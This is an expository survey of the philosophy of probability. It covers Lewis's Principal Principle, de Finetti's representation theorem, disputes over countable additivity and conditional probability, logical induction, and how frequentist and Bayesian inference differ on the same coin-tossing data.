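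Donald Gillies responds to the paradox by tying propensities to long series of trials. Suppose someone picks one frisbee at random from each day's output and considers only the days on which it is defective. The frisbee will have come from the first machine on about 2/3 of those days, and the set-up has a propensity to produce this frequency. As Hájek notes, Gillies therefore denies that the paradox forces propensity theorists to abandon Kolmogorov's axioms. Humphreys accepts that the frequency is objective, but objects that Gillies has brought back the reference class, which single-case propensities were meant to avoid.

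Other philosophers have changed the calculus. James Fetzer and Donald Nute developed a "probabilistic causal calculus" for propensities. Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, argues that Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which treat conditional probability as basic, can avoid the original paradox because they don't require every conditional probability to have an inverse. But many pairs of events have no tendency linking them in either direction, and even Rényi's axioms sometimes require a conditional probability for such a pair. *Propensities and pragmatism* instead rejects the assumption that propensities are probabilities, and recommends going back to Peirce.

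### The Principal Principle

David Lewis thought that the best way to understand chance was to ask how it ought to affect credence. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), proposed a rule that he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is the credence function of a reasonable person who has not yet learned anything, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence compatible with X. If you are sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads at noon, and have no inadmissible evidence, your credence in heads should be 50 percent.

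Lewis tests this with variations on the example. In one, the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain certain that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Your credence should also remain at 50 percent, because the earlier results are relevant only as evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of the chance.

If you aren't sure of the chance, your credence should be an average. With credences of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.51 that the chance of heads is 50, 35 and 80 percent, your credence in heads should be

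0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome other than through the chance. Testimony from someone who saw the coin land heads is inadmissible, for example. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a crystal ball that reliably shows the future. If the ball shows heads, you should be almost certain of heads, even though the chance is still 50 percent.

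Lewis admitted that he couldn't define admissibility, but he suggested that information about history up to the time in question is generally admissible, as is information about how chances depend on history. Information about later chances may not be. For example, you might enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and choose your turns by tossing a coin, with a 42 percent chance of reaching the centre by noon. If someone tells you at the entrance that your chance will have fallen to 26 percent by 11:30, that information is inadmissible because it reveals that your first few turns will go badly.

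The principle also specifies how frequencies count as evidence. Suppose you think a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.7, and consider the two equally likely. The probability of getting exactly 7 heads in 10 tosses is about 0.117 if the chance is 0.5, and about 0.267 if it is 0.7. The principle requires you to use these values in Bayes's theorem. If you then observe 7 heads, your credence that the chance is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.267 / (0.117 + 0.267), or about 0.69.

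Lewis used the principle to argue that chances obey the axioms. Let H be the complete history of the world up to some time, and T a complete theory of how chances depend on history. Both are admissible and together they determine the chance of A, so the chance must equal C(A | H and T). Reasonable credences satisfy the finite axioms, and conditionalising on H and T preserves this, so chances satisfy them too. This argument is only as strong as the arguments that credences should satisfy the axioms, but it does not assume that chance is a kind of probability.

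Lewis's chances also obey the ratio formula. Once the photon has passed through the mirror, its chance of having reached the mirror is 1, because what has already happened is no longer a matter of chance. Humphreys dislikes the idea that norms of belief could constrain a physical tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that this conflict could be resolved by recognising two concepts of propensity. One kind guides credences and obeys the usual calculus, while a causal kind doesn't. This seems reasonable, since the best measure of a cause's influence may not be the best guide to what to expect.

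### Chance and the best system

Under the Principal Principle, people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, but the principle doesn't explain why. In *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, Loewer (2004) finds it mysterious that the strength of a physical tendency could determine what anyone ought to believe. After proposing the principle, Lewis defended an account of chance that makes it easier to understand why chances should guide belief.

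On Lewis's account, the laws of nature are the theorems of the true system that best balances simplicity and strength. If systems can include probabilities, the best one must also balance these with fit, which is how probable a system makes the actual history of the world. Chances are the probabilities that follow from the best system's laws. Schwarz judges models by the same standards, but Lewis, unlike Schwarz, holds that a statement about chance is true or false, depending on the pattern of events over the whole history of the world.

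The best-system account is closer to frequentism than to Popper's view, but it avoids some of the problems of counting. A simple law about radium covers every radium atom, including one in unusual surroundings that nobody repeats. The chance can also differ from the actual frequency, because 1/2 may give a simpler system than 0.5003. Lewis believed that chances between 0 and 1 were impossible in a deterministic world, but Loewer disagrees. Adding a probability distribution over the world's initial conditions to deterministic laws, as statistical mechanics does, can make a system far more informative without making it much more complicated.

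Loewer's explanation of why chances should guide belief starts from fit, which is how high a probability a system gives to what actually happens. A system with good fit is informative only to someone who adopts its probabilities as credences, so the best system is chosen on the assumption that people will use its chances that way. This makes the Principal Principle less mysterious than it is for propensities. People must still work out which system is best from the part of history they have seen, assuming that the rest will follow a similar pattern.

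Lewis called one technical problem the "big bad bug". Loewer illustrates it with a world of 1,000 coin tosses, about half of them heads, with no simple pattern. The best system gives heads a chance of 1/2 on every toss. Suppose that 250 of the first 500 tosses have landed heads. The chance that the other 500 will all land heads is (1/2)⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. But if they did, there would be 750 heads in total, and a different system would be best. Anyone who knows that the world contains only these tosses, and that 1/2 is the correct chance, can therefore rule out this future and should give it a credence of 0, whereas the Principal Principle requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹.

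In 1980, Lewis took this kind of conflict as a reason to doubt that chances could depend on the global pattern of events. By 1994, he preferred to revise the principle:

C(A | T) = P(A | T),

where T is the complete theory of chance and P gives the chances. On the revised rule, credence follows the chance of A *given that T is correct*, which for the 500 heads is 0. The two principles give almost the same results in practice, so the problem is a weak reason to reject the best-system account. Propensity theorists don't need the revision, because a propensity of 1/2 is compatible with any sequence of heads and tails. But that is also why a propensity is so hard to identify from the events it produces.

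### De Finetti's representation theorem

Bruno de Finetti denied that there are any chances for beliefs to follow, so he had to explain what statisticians are doing when they estimate a coin's unknown probability of heads. Hintikka describes the representation theorem as de Finetti's solution to a problem that his own subjectivism had created.

The theorem is about exchangeable credences. Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* defines a finite sequence as exchangeable if reordering the results never changes their probability. For three coin tosses, HHT, HTH and THH must therefore have the same probability. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite part of it is.

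Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Tosses of the bartender's coin, which has a 70 percent bias in an unknown direction, are exchangeable because "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" both have probability 0.21. They are not independent, because heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more likely.

De Finetti proved that if someone's credences about an infinite sequence of tosses are exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution Q over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular sequence of n results with k heads,

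P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(θ).

The integral is an average, weighted by Q, of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the probability of the sequence if the coin has a fixed chance θ of heads and the tosses are independent. So although the theorem starts only from the person's opinions about tosses, their credences are the same as those of someone who believes in such a chance, doesn't know its value, and spreads their credence over the possible values according to Q.

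If Q is uniform, every range of θ gets a weight equal to its length. The integral then works out as k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. A particular sequence with 7 heads in 10 tosses has probability 7! × 3!/11! = 1/1320. The same sequence followed by another head has probability 8! × 3!/12! = 1/1980. The probability of heads on the eleventh toss, given the first ten, is therefore

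(1/1980) / (1/1320) = 8/12.

In general, the answer is (k + 1)/(n + 2). *Probability and Chance* calls this Laplace's rule of succession and notes that Rudolf Carnap also arrived at it.

Someone with a different Q may start far away but end up close. If Q's density is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴, most of its weight is near 1/2, and 7 heads in 10 tosses raise the probability of heads only to 12/20, or 0.6. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the uniform Q gives 0.700 and this one gives 0.698. A believer in chance would conclude that both people are discovering the coin's bias. De Finetti could reply that they are learning from the same frequencies, and that exchangeability explains why their credences converge. (Physicists have also proved a version of the theorem for quantum states.)

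### Does the theorem remove chance?

*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) defends de Finetti's approach, while acknowledging that people seem able to discover chances and be wrong about them. *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) observes that the approach is popular with some statisticians and philosophers but is not widely accepted. One reason for doubt is that de Finetti's theorem applies only to people who judge the tosses to be exchangeable.

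It isn't obvious that a reasonable person would make this judgement. Suppose ten tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, starting with heads. With a uniform Q, the probability of heads next is 6/12, as it would be after five heads and five tails in any other order. But most people would begin to suspect a pattern. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.01 that the results will alternate this way forever, and otherwise uses the uniform Q. The uniform Q gives the ten alternating results a probability of only 1/2772, so after seeing them this person should be about 97 percent confident of the pattern and 98 percent confident of heads next. After most other sequences with five heads, they should be only 50 percent confident of heads next, so their credences are not exchangeable.

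Schwarz thinks that every rational person should leave some room for such possibilities, including processes in which each result depends on the one before. There are versions of the theorem for weaker symmetries, but he argues that a reasonable mixture of all these possibilities wouldn't have any useful symmetry. Someone who believes in chance can naturally explain that exchangeability is appropriate when the tosses are independent and have the same chance of heads. De Finetti can't use this explanation. He can still treat exchangeability as a good approximation when a person considers patterns very unlikely, but the person has to make that judgement without appealing to chance.

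The theorem can also fail for finite sequences, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* points out. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball and you draw both without replacement, "red then black" and "black then red" each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. Two reds are impossible, but de Finetti's formula gives them probability 0 only if all of Q's weight is on θ = 0, and then red could never come up.

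This is a minor difficulty when the sequence could easily have been much longer. If the urn held 500 red balls and 500 black ones, the probability of drawing two reds would be about 0.2497, close to the 0.25 for independent draws. *deFinetti’s Theorem Part II* describes a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that measures this gap in general. De Finetti therefore needs only opinions about series much longer than the one at hand, not an infinite series of tosses.

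Dogmatic credences are a more serious problem. If Q puts all its weight on θ = 1/2, the person's credences are exchangeable and satisfy the axioms, but a million heads in a row would leave their credence in heads on the next toss at 1/2. Similarly, at one extreme setting of Carnap's system of inductive logic, no number of black ravens is evidence that the next raven will be black. Lewis has a similar problem, since he says that frequencies lead people to the right chance unless their initial credences are "irremediably biased". But Lewis can say that the dogmatic person is mistaken about the coin, while de Finetti can say only that other people have different opinions and that the person's predictions will keep going wrong.

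The theorem therefore makes chance unnecessary for much of ordinary statistics, but it doesn't show that chances don't exist. Someone who believes in them can accept the theorem and read Q as a credence about an unknown chance. This reading seems more natural for radium, because everyone could agree on a half-life and still be wrong.

Exchangeability may help explain why chances should guide belief. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, use it to derive Lewis's rule. They consider laws that require the history of the world to be algorithmically random in Per Martin-Löf's sense. If such a law requires a sequence of tosses to be random for a coin with probability 0.7 of heads, the long-run frequency of heads must be 0.7. A person who is certain of the law and has exchangeable credences must then put all of Q's weight on 0.7, so their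 credence in heads on any given toss is 0.7. The derivation needs a stronger kind of law than usual, one that rules out an endless series of heads instead of only giving it probability 0.

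## Which axioms the interpretations dispute

Finite frequencies, the credences of rational people and Lewis's chances all satisfy the three finite axioms, and propensity theorists can at least stipulate that propensities do. Philosophers agree less about countable additivity and the ratio formula for conditional probability. They also dispute whether a credence has to be a single exact number, and whether anyone could be certain of every logical truth, as the axioms require.

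### A lottery over all the whole numbers

De Finetti thought that a person could reasonably have the same credence in every ticket of a lottery that draws one number from 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. If that credence were positive, say one in a million, the first two million tickets would have a total probability of 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. The credence must therefore be 0. Countable additivity then makes the probability of drawing some number 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although the lottery is certain to produce a number. Limiting frequencies can violate countable additivity in the same way.

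The axiom rules out more than equal credences. Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that it forces every distribution over the whole numbers to put most of the probability on a finite set. Even someone who knows nothing about how the lottery works must be 99 percent sure that the winning number lies below some particular limit. Kolmogorov adopted the axiom arbitrarily, because it was expedient, and that is no reason for anyone to be so confident.

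Fréchet took de Finetti's examples to show that not every event can have a probability if countable additivity holds. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) reports de Finetti's reply that Fréchet had misunderstood him. Denying some events a probability doesn't resolve the conflict in the lottery example, because it arises from the single tickets and the certain event.

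For continuous quantities, though, countable additivity leaves some events without probabilities. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) gives the standard proof. Suppose probability is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, so that shifting a set along the interval doesn't change its probability. The axiom of choice lets one divide the interval into a countable infinity of sets that are shifted copies of one another. If each copy had probability 0, the total would be 0, and if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. The total has to be 1, so the copies can't be assigned probabilities. A probability that is only finitely additive can avoid these gaps.

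### The price of dropping countable additivity

An example that goes back to the mathematician Lester Dubins shows what can go wrong without the axiom. A fair coin decides between two lotteries. After heads, the organiser tosses another coin until it lands heads and announces the number of tosses, so the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. After tails, the organiser announces a number from de Finetti's lottery. You hear only the number, which turns out to be 7. Then

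P(heads and 7) = 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256

P(tails and 7) = 1/2 × 0 = 0,

so P(heads | 7) = 1. The same calculation works for every other number. You therefore know in advance that you will become certain of heads whatever number you hear, yet your credence in heads is now 1/2.

This violates conglomerability, the principle that an event's probability must lie within the range of its conditional probabilities given each of a set of mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every case. Here, all the conditional probabilities are 1. Stewart and Nielsen (2021) note in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* that a probability function satisfies this principle for every countable set of alternatives exactly when it is countably additive.

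A bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on heads from you for $0.51 before the announcement and sell it back to you for $0.99 afterwards. Each price would look favourable to you when you accepted it, but you would be sure to lose $0.48. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) defends de Finetti's rejection of countable additivity and concludes that conditionalisation must be given up as a general rule. You would then no longer be committed to the update that the bookmaker exploits, but Bayesians would need another account of learning.

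Someone who gives every ticket in de Finetti's lottery the same credence of winning also faces a sure loss on bets made all at once. Since their credence in each ticket is 0, they should be glad to sell a bet that pays $1 if that ticket wins, for any positive price. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* constructs a set of bets that amounts to selling this bet on ticket 1 for $1/3, ticket 2 for $1/9, ticket 3 for $1/27 and so on. The seller collects $0.50 in total and has to pay out $1 whichever ticket wins.

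De Finetti wasn't troubled by this, because he required only that no *finite* set of bets should guarantee a loss. *Beyond finite additivity* points out that the bookmaker has to buy every ticket to be sure of winning. It adds that the well-known accuracy arguments also seem to need a further assumption to establish countable additivity.

The betting argument may also prove too much. If a dart lands at a random point on a line, each point has probability 0. Someone willing to bet at exactly fair prices would give away a $1 ticket on every point and be sure to lose $1. Avoiding this loss would mean giving up all continuous distributions, which physicists use constantly. Critics therefore call countable additivity an arbitrary stopping point. Easwaran answers with Brian Skyrms's suggestion that people should have to accept a bet only if its price is better than fair. In the lottery, the bookmaker's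 extra payments shrink quickly enough to total $0.50, but any uncountable collection of positive payments has an infinite total, so the bookmaker can't exploit someone who bets on the dart.

Easwaran's other argument applies to chances as well as credences. Every number has a higher probability in the coin-tossing lottery than in de Finetti's, so every ticket-holder would do better to switch, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran finds this absurd and concludes that de Finetti's lottery doesn't have genuine probabilities. Stewart and Nielsen reply that anyone who accepts his premise must also accept conglomerability, which opponents of countable additivity have already given up. They are probably right that the argument won't persuade those opponents, but a neutral reader may count both results against de Finetti's view.

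The case for countable additivity seems stronger for chances than for credences. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) argues that no random process could pick a whole number with every number equally likely, and that even if rational credences could violate the axiom, it wouldn't follow that chances can.

One might instead give each ticket an infinitesimal probability, above 0 but below every ordinary positive number. Hájek objects that nobody can specify which infinitesimal it is, and that countable additivity doesn't make sense for such numbers. Easwaran's comparison would still hold, since an infinitesimal is smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n.

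### Conditioning on events of probability 0

The ratio formula defines P(A | B) only if P(B) is above 0. Hájek argues that conditional probabilities often exist when the ratio doesn't. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the Earth's surface, treated as a perfect sphere. If it lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the formula gives 0/0. Similarly, the probability that a fair coin lands heads if Joe tosses it fairly is 1/2, even for someone who has no credence about whether Joe will toss it.

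Choosing different probabilities doesn't solve the problem. At most n mutually exclusive events can each have a probability of 1/n or more. If there are uncountably many such events, all but a countable number must therefore have probability 0, an infinitesimal probability, or no probability at all. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic concept, and that the ratio formula is only a constraint on it when the relevant probabilities exist. Easwaran thinks that defenders of the formula can probably explain cases like Joe's, but finds the zero-probability cases convincing for every interpretation except actual frequencies. The exception arises because an event with frequency 0 in a finite series never happened, which leaves no cases to count.

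It can be hard to say what the missing value should be. Take the great circle made up of the Greenwich meridian and its continuation on the far side of the Earth. If the random point lies on this circle, how probable is it that it also lies within 30 degrees of one of the poles? There are at least three plausible answers:

- That part of the circle is a third of its length, which suggests 1/3.
- Suppose you learn only which meridian circle the point is on. By symmetry, every such circle should give the same answer, so conglomerability requires it to equal the probability before you learned anything. That is the polar regions' share of the Earth's surface, about 0.134.
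- Now choose new poles where the circle crosses the equator. The circle is still a meridian circle, but the old polar regions lie around the new equator. A band within 30 degrees of the equator covers half the surface, so the same reasoning gives 1/2.

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probabilities given an event of probability 0 exist only relative to a set of alternatives that includes the event, such as all the meridian circles through a given pair of poles. The statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld find this unacceptable, because a statistician who learns that such an event occurred needs an answer based on that event alone.

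Easwaran sides with Kolmogorov and argues that an experiment determines the alternatives. If an instrument reports which meridian circle a point is on, the alternatives are the other meridian circles it could have reported. The alternatives also matter in finite cases. Suppose two of three prisoners will be executed, and a guard tells the third prisoner that the first will be. The guard might instead have named the second. If he is equally likely to name either one when the third prisoner is to survive, the third prisoner's chance of survival is still 1/3, not 1/2.

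Karl Popper's system of the 1950s treats conditional probability as basic and as a function of only two propositions. One of his six conditions is the product rule from Cox's theorem. John Kemeny showed that, if there are finitely many basic sentences, a system like this amounts to a ranked list of ordinary probability functions. To condition on B, one uses the first function on the list that gives B a positive probability.

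For example, the first function might give heads and tails probability 1/2 each, while the second gives 0.9 to the coin landing on its edge and 0.1 to it rolling down a drain. The probability that the coin lands on its edge is 0, but its probability given neither heads nor tails is 0.9. The first function doesn't determine the second, so ordinary probabilities don't determine all the conditional ones. When there are uncountably many outcomes, however, such systems can violate conglomerability even if they are countably additive.

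Rényi's axioms, which also start from conditional probability, allow only some events to serve as conditions. His system offers a substitute for de Finetti's lottery. Every whole number gets a weight of 1, and only finite sets can serve as conditions. The probability of an even number, given that the number is between 1 and 10, is 5/10. Countable additivity holds under each permitted condition. But the total weight is infinite, so no number has a probability until someone specifies a finite set. Easwaran notes that requiring a condition also suits actual frequencies, which always need a reference class.

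### Credences without exact values

Kolmogorov's P assigns each event one exact number. Hájek doubts that you could specify your credence that the Democrats will win the next election to infinitely many decimal places. A common proposal is to represent your opinion by a set of probability functions, one for each way of making it precise. Each function still satisfies the axioms, but your credence is the range of probabilities they assign, such as 0.1 to 0.9 for a Democratic win.

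De Finetti assumed that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price, but someone with this range might buy a $1 ticket on the Democrats only for $0.10 or less and sell one only for $0.90 or more. These prices don't expose them to a sure loss, so the Dutch book argument doesn't require exact credences.

A standard objection is that learning can make the range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose you are exactly 50 percent confident that a fair coin, unrelated to the election, landed heads. After the election, a friend who knows both results tells you that they match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the Democrats won, or it landed tails and they lost. For a function that gives the Democrats probability d,

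P(match) = 1/2 × d + 1/2 × (1 − d) = 1/2

P(heads | match) = (1/2 × d) / (1/2) = d.

Your credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If your friend had said that the results don't match, each function would have given heads a probability of 1 − d, which covers the same range. You could have known in advance that either answer would make your opinion about the coin less precise.

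Each function still satisfies conglomerability here, because it has equal probabilities of moving to d or 1 − d, and these average 1/2. A defender can add that the news ties the coin to an event you know little about. But it is still odd that either answer would make you give up an exact credence in heads, and someone about to bet on the coin might prefer not to ask.

### Certainty about logic and mathematics

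A logical truth holds in every possible outcome, so normalisation gives it probability 1. This is harmless for frequencies, but for credences it means that a rational person must be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. The same applies to mathematical truths if they also hold in every outcome. Someone who is 50 percent confident that a 300-digit number is prime then breaks the axioms, which require a credence of 0 or 1. In 1967, Ian Hacking complained that this standard is unrealistic and proposed relating a person's credences to what they know instead of to everything that follows from it.

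*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, weakens the Dutch book standard. Its algorithm gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50 percent means that anyone can buy or sell a share for $0.50. The prices form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

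The algorithm can therefore be uncertain about a theorem that nobody has proved, as long as it doesn't keep making mistakes that a fast strategy could exploit. It learns to use patterns to predict which statements are true, often long before it can check them. When it finds no pattern, it learns to rely on suitable statistics. For example, it might assign a probability of 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7.

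*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure provability rather than truth. If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, neither a share in it nor a share in its negation would ever pay. Logical induction therefore values a trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsity that is consistent with the proofs found so far. One share in a sentence and one in its negation are then worth $1 together, even if neither is ever proved.

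Logical induction guarantees that prices obey Kolmogorov's axioms only in the limit, so the prices on a given day can break them. An algorithm could even set absurd prices for the first million days and still count as a logical inductor, because traders can make only limited profits in that time. The theory shows how someone could learn mathematics without being logically omniscient, but it doesn't determine how confident they should be today that the 300-digit number is prime.

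### How the interpretations compare

| Interpretation | Finite axioms | Countable additivity | Ratio formula | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite frequencies | Satisfied, by counting | Satisfied trivially | Satisfied whenever B occurs | Satisfied |
| Limiting frequencies | Satisfied where the limits exist, but "A and B" may have no limit | Can fail | Undefined if B has frequency 0 | Satisfied where the limits exist |
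| Rational credences | Needed, but demand certainty of every logical truth | Rejected by de Finetti, needed for conglomerability | Satisfied if P(B) is above 0, but disputed as a definition | Disputed |
| Propensities | Stipulated | Can be stipulated | Disputed because of Humphreys's paradox | Usually assumed |
| Lewis's chances | Satisfied if reasonable credences satisfy them | Needs a separate argument | Satisfied if P(B) is above 0 | Usually assumed |

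## Whether the interpretation changes what one infers from data

Infinite lotteries seldom arise in statistics, and for everyday calculations frequentists and Bayesians use the same axioms but apply them to different things. Frequentists assign probabilities to data on the assumption that a hypothesis is true, while Bayesians also assign probabilities to the hypotheses. *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism* treats the whole dispute over what probability means as a disguised dispute over statistical method. If so, a person's interpretation of P should affect what they infer from the same data.

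The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) describes a hypothetical student who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured into a cup first. She is right about all five cups she tastes. The probability of doing this by guessing is 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent, so a frequentist test at the usual 5 percent significance level rejects the hypothesis that she is guessing.

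The 3 percent is the probability that she would pass by guessing, not the probability that she is guessing. Suppose 1,000 students take the test, and 10 of them can taste the difference without fail. Those 10 pass, along with about 31 of the other 990, so about three quarters of those who pass are guessing. If 500 students had the ability, only about 3 percent of those who pass would be guessing. This calculation uses Bayes's theorem, but a frequentist can accept it because every number in it is a share of students. The disagreement starts when nobody knows how common the ability is, or when the hypothesis is about something unique, such as a law of nature. On the frequency interpretation, such a hypothesis is either true or false, with no probability in between, but a Bayesian can still have a credence in it.

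### Nine heads and three tails

*The likelihood principle*, a section of an online econometrics textbook, works through an example that Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips popularized in 1976. Someone tosses a coin and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. Let θ be the coin's probability of heads. The null hypothesis (the one being tested) is that θ = 1/2, and the alternative is that θ is higher. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

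Which results count as extreme depends on when the experimenter meant to stop. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, they are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads, and the p-value is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073.

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the extreme results are those with at least 9 heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain no more than two tails, so the p-value is

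(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

At the 5 percent significance level, the second experimenter rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair and the first does not, although they may have seen the same tosses.

For a Bayesian, the plan makes no difference. The probability of the data is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second, where the last toss has to be a tail. Statisticians call this probability, as a function of θ, the likelihood. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes's theorem, so with a uniform prior both experimenters get the posterior density 2860θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The probability that θ is below 1/2 is then 378/8192, or about 0.046.

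The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. With a prior density proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴, which favours coins close to fair, the probability that θ is below 1/2 is about 0.095. Both priors give a probability of 0 to the coin being exactly fair. Suppose someone instead starts with a credence of 1/2 that the coin is exactly fair and spreads the other half evenly over values of θ from 1/2 to 1. The data are 2.73 times as probable under the spread of values as under exact fairness, a ratio that Bayesians call the Bayes factor. This person should still be 27 percent confident that the coin is fair, although one of the frequentists rejected that hypothesis on the same data.

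### Should unobserved results matter?

According to the likelihood principle, two results whose likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor support the same conclusions about θ. Bayesian inference satisfies this principle automatically if the prior doesn't depend on the experimental plan. P-values violate it because their calculation includes the probabilities of results that never occurred.

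That can seem absurd. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells an old example of John Pratt's in which an engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, and a statistician calculates a p-value. He then notices that her meter can't read above 10, which calls for a new calculation. She tells him that she would have switched to another meter for higher voltages, so the original p-value stands. The next day she finds that the other meter was broken, and he says he must redo the analysis. She objects that she learned exactly what she would have learned if the other meter had worked.

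In an example frequentists use, a researcher measures a quantity whose true mean is 0 and keeps taking measurements until the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0, which would give a p-value below 0.05 if the sample size had been fixed. The researcher eventually reaches that threshold with probability 1. If the researcher takes at most 10 measurements, the chance of a false alarm is about 19 percent, and with at most 100 it is about 37 percent. As *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) recounts, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage acknowledged this in 1963 but still held that the data have exactly the same import as if the researcher had planned the final sample size from the start.

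The strength of this objection depends on the prior. If a Bayesian gives a positive probability to the mean being exactly 0, and the mean is in fact 0, the Bayes factor against 0 has at most a 1 in 20 probability of ever reaching 20, however long the researcher keeps collecting data. But under a flat prior, the middle 95 percent of the posterior extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so the researcher can always keep collecting data until this interval excludes 0. The Bayesian can reply that the flat prior already gave an exact value of 0 no probability, but this is a good answer only if 0 was never a serious possibility.

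### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many frequentists accept.

The first, conditionality, says that when an experiment is picked at random, the evidence is the same as if the experiment actually performed had been the only one planned. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, illustrates it with David Cox's example of two measuring instruments, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of a million. A coin toss decides which one to use. Suppose the reading is 3 and the null hypothesis is a true value of 0. The one-sided p-value is about 0.001 for the precise instrument and 0.499 for the other. Averaging them gives 0.25, which misrepresents both measurements.

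The second principle, sufficiency, says that two results of the same experiment are equivalent if the difference between them carries no information about θ.

Suppose a fair coin decides between the two plans for tossing the suspect coin. By conditionality, 9 heads and 3 tails under the first plan is the same evidence whether the experimenter or the fair coin chose the plan. The same is true of the second plan. In this combined experiment, the likelihoods of the two results are 110θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 27.5θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Given that one of them occurred, the probability that it was the first is 110/137.5 = 0.8, whatever θ is. Learning which one occurred therefore gives no information about θ, so by sufficiency the two results are equivalent. Together, conditionality and sufficiency imply that 9 heads and 3 tails is the same evidence under either plan.

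Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist methods, rejects Birnbaum's argument. To treat the two results as equivalent within the combined experiment, a frequentist would average over the plans and report (0.073 + 0.033)/2 ≈ 0.053 for both. Conditionality forbids this average and requires the value for the plan actually used, either 0.073 or 0.033. In Mayo's view, Birnbaum can equate these three values only by contradicting himself or by assuming his conclusion.

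Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Birnbaum's conditionality principle states only that two situations provide the same evidence, not which calculation to perform. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, trace the problem to Mayo's version of sufficiency, which applies to the output of a statistical method, whereas conditionality applies to the conclusion a person draws. If both apply to conclusions, Birnbaum's proof is valid. Someone who reports 0.073 under one plan and 0.033 under the other satisfies conditionality but violates sufficiency in the combined experiment.

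Dawid, Peña and Berger seem to be right about the logic. Mayo (2014) insists in *Rejoinder* that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, but a frequentist can deny, without faulting the proof, that sufficiency applies across different plans, since the plan determines how often a method goes wrong. Dawid grants that this is consistent but finds it ad hoc. Birnbaum later abandoned the likelihood principle because it allowed interpretations that could be "seriously misleading with high probability". He came to think that a concept of evidence is plausible only if it seldom yields strong evidence against a true hypothesis.

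### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. One standard procedure keeps every value of θ that a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level would not reject in either direction. A 95 percent credible interval contains 95 percent of the posterior probability, here with 2.5 percent left out at each end. For 9 heads and 3 tails, they are:

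| Interval for θ | 12 tosses planned | Stop at third tail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 0.428 to 0.945 | 0.482 to 0.945 |
| 95% credible, uniform prior | 0.462 to 0.909 | 0.462 to 0.909 |

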